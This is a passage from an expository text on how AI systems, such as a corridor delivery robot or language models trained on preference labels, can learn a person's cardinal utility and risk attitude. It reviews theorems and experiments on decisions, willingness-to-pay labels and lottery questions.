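If every value of q is equally common, p_c is 1, and 185 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. That is precise enough to distinguish a person with r = 11 from one with r = 9. If close calls are only a tenth as common, the learner needs about 1,850 decisions. A researcher who can choose the probabilities needs far fewer, since five error-free answers narrow c to an interval about 0.03 wide.

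If the person always knows whether the way is clear, p_c is zero and the theorem no longer applies. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can then recover c. For any algorithm, there is some value of c that it misses by a given margin at least half the time, however many decisions it sees. Everyone goes when the way is clear and waits when it isn't, whether a pass is worth 11 or 9, so these decisions reveal less about c than decisions made under uncertainty.

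The theorem requires that the person never make random errors and that the learner know the probability of a clear way in each situation, given what the person can see. Laidlaw and Russell relax the assumption that the person uses all the available information. Someone might watch how far away a pedestrian is and ignore which way they are facing. If the learner knows which information the person ignores, it needs no more decisions than before. If it has to work this out, then under a further technical condition the number needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. But if the learner assumes only that the person's decisions are nearly optimal, and nothing about how they fall short, even unlimited decisions don't reveal c.

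None of this covers people who distort probabilities, a case Laidlaw and Russell leave to future work. Someone who sees the outcomes as gains and gives a probability of 0.54 a weight of 0.476 switches choices at 0.54, and collecting more decisions only narrows the learner's estimate around the wrong value.

### Using several environments

A person's choice in each corridor with a different risk places a bound on r. If they go ahead where the chance of a bump is 50%, r is above 10 under expected utility. If they wait where it is 60%, r is below 15. Also going ahead at 5% adds nothing, because that requires only that r exceed 0.53. Going ahead at 52% and waiting at 53% would place r between 10.8 and 11.3. Corridors are most informative when their risk is close to the level at which the person switches from going ahead to waiting.

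However, changing only the probability can't reveal a distorted weight, because any consistent person has one switching point, and some value of r explains it under expected utility. So the environments must also differ in their outcomes. If a longer wait gives the person a second switching point, the learner can check whether one set of values explains both.

Lazzati and Metelli apply the same idea to sequential tasks, where the reward is known but the person's utility for the total is not. One of their algorithms searches for a utility under which the person's behaviour is nearly optimal in every environment. In simulations with several environments, the algorithm sometimes worked best with much smaller adjustments than it needed for demonstrations from a single task. Lazzati and Metelli attribute this to there being fewer suitable utilities to find. The approach assumes that the person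 has the same utility in every environment, which might not be true if they are more cautious in a hospital corridor than in an office corridor.

### Prices in place of lotteries

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that people who train language models also need cardinal information. They prove that no algorithm that learns only which response is better can always select the best model. Their proof uses two models and two prompts, with each model better on a different prompt. Two developers may agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they would give the same answers even though they want different models.

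A model's developer doesn't know which prompt will come next, so the problem resembles a choice between lotteries. Whitfill and Slocum use a theorem about choice under uncertainty to show that the developer should maximise a sum of rewards over prompts. The same reasoning applies to a robot that must trade better behaviour in a kitchen against better behaviour in a corridor.

They collected willingness-to-pay judgements instead of choices between lotteries. Five labellers compared over 25,000 pairs of responses and stated the most they would pay to get the better one, though they never actually paid. The labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response.

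One experiment tested whether the prices helped identify the model that labellers preferred. Labellers gave a choice and a price for responses to each of three prompts, then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on the prices favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the prices favoured the preferred model 92% of the time. Because the same people gave the prices and the overall judgement, some of this agreement could reflect a wish to be consistent.

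In another experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained a full language model on the data, with and without prices. It gave the preferred response about as often either way, 51.6% of the time with prices and 51.1% without. When they weighted each case by its price, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained with prices did worse on differences of style and better on differences of substance, as one would expect if the prices focused its training on the more important cases.

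These results support asking people how much a difference matters, but they provide little information about risk attitude. Whitfill and Slocum mention lottery choices only as an idea for future work. Their theory treats a difference in price as a difference in utility, which requires every extra dollar to add the same utility, even when the person faces a gamble. The delivery robot's user under reading B might not fit this assumption. They could reasonably offer the same price for every minute saved and still prefer a sure 5 minutes to a gamble on 16 or none. A robot that averaged those prices would again choose the gamble, so it would still need a lottery question to learn the user's caution.

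### Showing a lottery to a robot's user

A researcher can tell a person the odds of a bump or show them a sample of possible outcomes. Tung and colleagues simulated their users, so no person had to watch the 50 runs used for each action.

A person who watches only a few runs may never see the rare event. If the chance of a bump is 2%, ten runs contain no bump 82% of the time, and 50 runs contain none 36% of the time. Someone who sees no bump will treat the action as safe, even if they weigh what they saw perfectly. If one of the ten runs contains a bump, the risk looks like 10%. A person would have to watch 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bump, which is a lot to watch before answering one question.

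Researchers call the difference between responses to stated and to sampled probabilities the description-experience gap. Imai and colleagues note that people often underweight rare events they learn about by sampling. The same user may therefore seem to dread a bump after reading that its probability is 2%, but hardly mind one after watching clips. Laidlaw and Russell cite the gap as a reason to prefer observing real decisions over asking questions, because people may find it hard to judge a query in the abstract.

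A learner that uses both displays should fit separate weights for each. It could also use trade-off questions, where the weight cancels, but only if the display leads people to give the uncertain event the same weight every time. Drawing a fresh set of runs for each question would break this condition, since the event might appear twice in one sample and never in the next. A researcher might instead show one clip of each outcome and state how often that outcome happens. This makes the outcomes vivid and keeps the odds correct, but the researcher would still have to measure how people weight odds presented this way.

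### A sequence of questions for the corridor

A researcher can combine these methods to decide what the robot should do in the narrow corridor. The trade-off method needs an outcome that varies by degrees, so the researcher uses the length of a wait. Suppose that letting the pedestrian pass takes 20 seconds, that every second of waiting is equally bad for the user, and that the user weights probabilities by Prelec's function with an exponent of 0.61. Suppose also that the user sees delays and bumps as losses compared with a quick pass. The researcher knows none of this and asks the following questions.

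| Question | This user's answers | What the answers fix |
|---|---|---|
| How long a certain wait is as bad as a certain bump? | 38 seconds | Where a bump ranks among waits |
| Which waits are equally spaced, by the trade-off method? | 0, 8.2, 16.3, 24.5, 32.7 and 40.8 seconds | Utility for waits and, with the answer above, for a bump |
| How long a certain wait is as bad as a 2%, 20% or 50% chance of a bump? | 3.8, 10 and 17 seconds | Weights of 0.10, 0.26 and 0.45 |
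| Is cutting a wait from 40 seconds to 20 as big an improvement as cutting it from 20 to none? | Yes | Whether riskless value matches utility at these points |

Probability weighting can't affect the answer about a certain bump, but knowing that a bump is as bad as a 38-second wait is not enough to decide whether the robot should risk one. If the penalty for waiting grew with the square of the time, a 20-second wait would have a penalty of 400 and a bump 1,444. The wait would then be much closer in value to a quick pass than to a bump, and the robot should wait rather than accept even odds of the two.

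The trade-off questions rule this out. An event, such as a second pedestrian turning up, decides which outcome occurs, and nobody needs to know its probability, although the answers in the table assume 50%. Without the event, the robot waits 60 seconds under one plan and 70 under the other. Both waits are longer than any in the sequence, so the outcomes stay in the same order. The user's answers are evenly spaced in seconds, so each extra second lowers the value by the same amount. On that scale, a quick pass is worth 0, waiting for the pedestrian −20 and a bump −38. A pass is 20 better than waiting and a bump is 18 worse. That ratio is close to the 11 to 10 that the robot had to distinguish from 9 to 10.

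In the questions about uncertain bumps, the outcomes of going ahead stay the same and only the odds change. Dividing each acceptable wait by 38 gives the weight. The last question matters only if the designer wants to compare this user with others or apply their attitude to risk in a new task. Attaching a payment to some options would express the whole scale in euros, and repeating some queries would show how consistent the user is.

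Finding each switching point to the nearest second takes about six choices if the user makes no mistakes, so the nine switching points in the table take about 54. A user who makes mistakes would need several times as many. The plan also fails at the start if the user would accept any wait to avoid a bump. The researcher would then need milder outcomes, such as a brushed sleeve, or lotteries with a small chance of a bump, where it is harder to separate the weight the user gives that chance from how bad the user finds the bump.

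The designer learns more from the full sequence than from a single even-chance query. A second user might have the same weights but find a bump as bad as a 42-second wait, so that a pass is worth about 9 on the original scale. An even chance of a bump feels to them like a 19-second wait, so they too would go ahead rather than wait 20 seconds. The designer therefore can't distinguish the two users from the single query, but can from the full sequence. The sequence also shows that, with the second user's values and the true odds, going ahead is as bad as a 21-second wait. The robot should go ahead if the designer respects the user's weighting of the risk, and wait if the designer regards it as a mistake.
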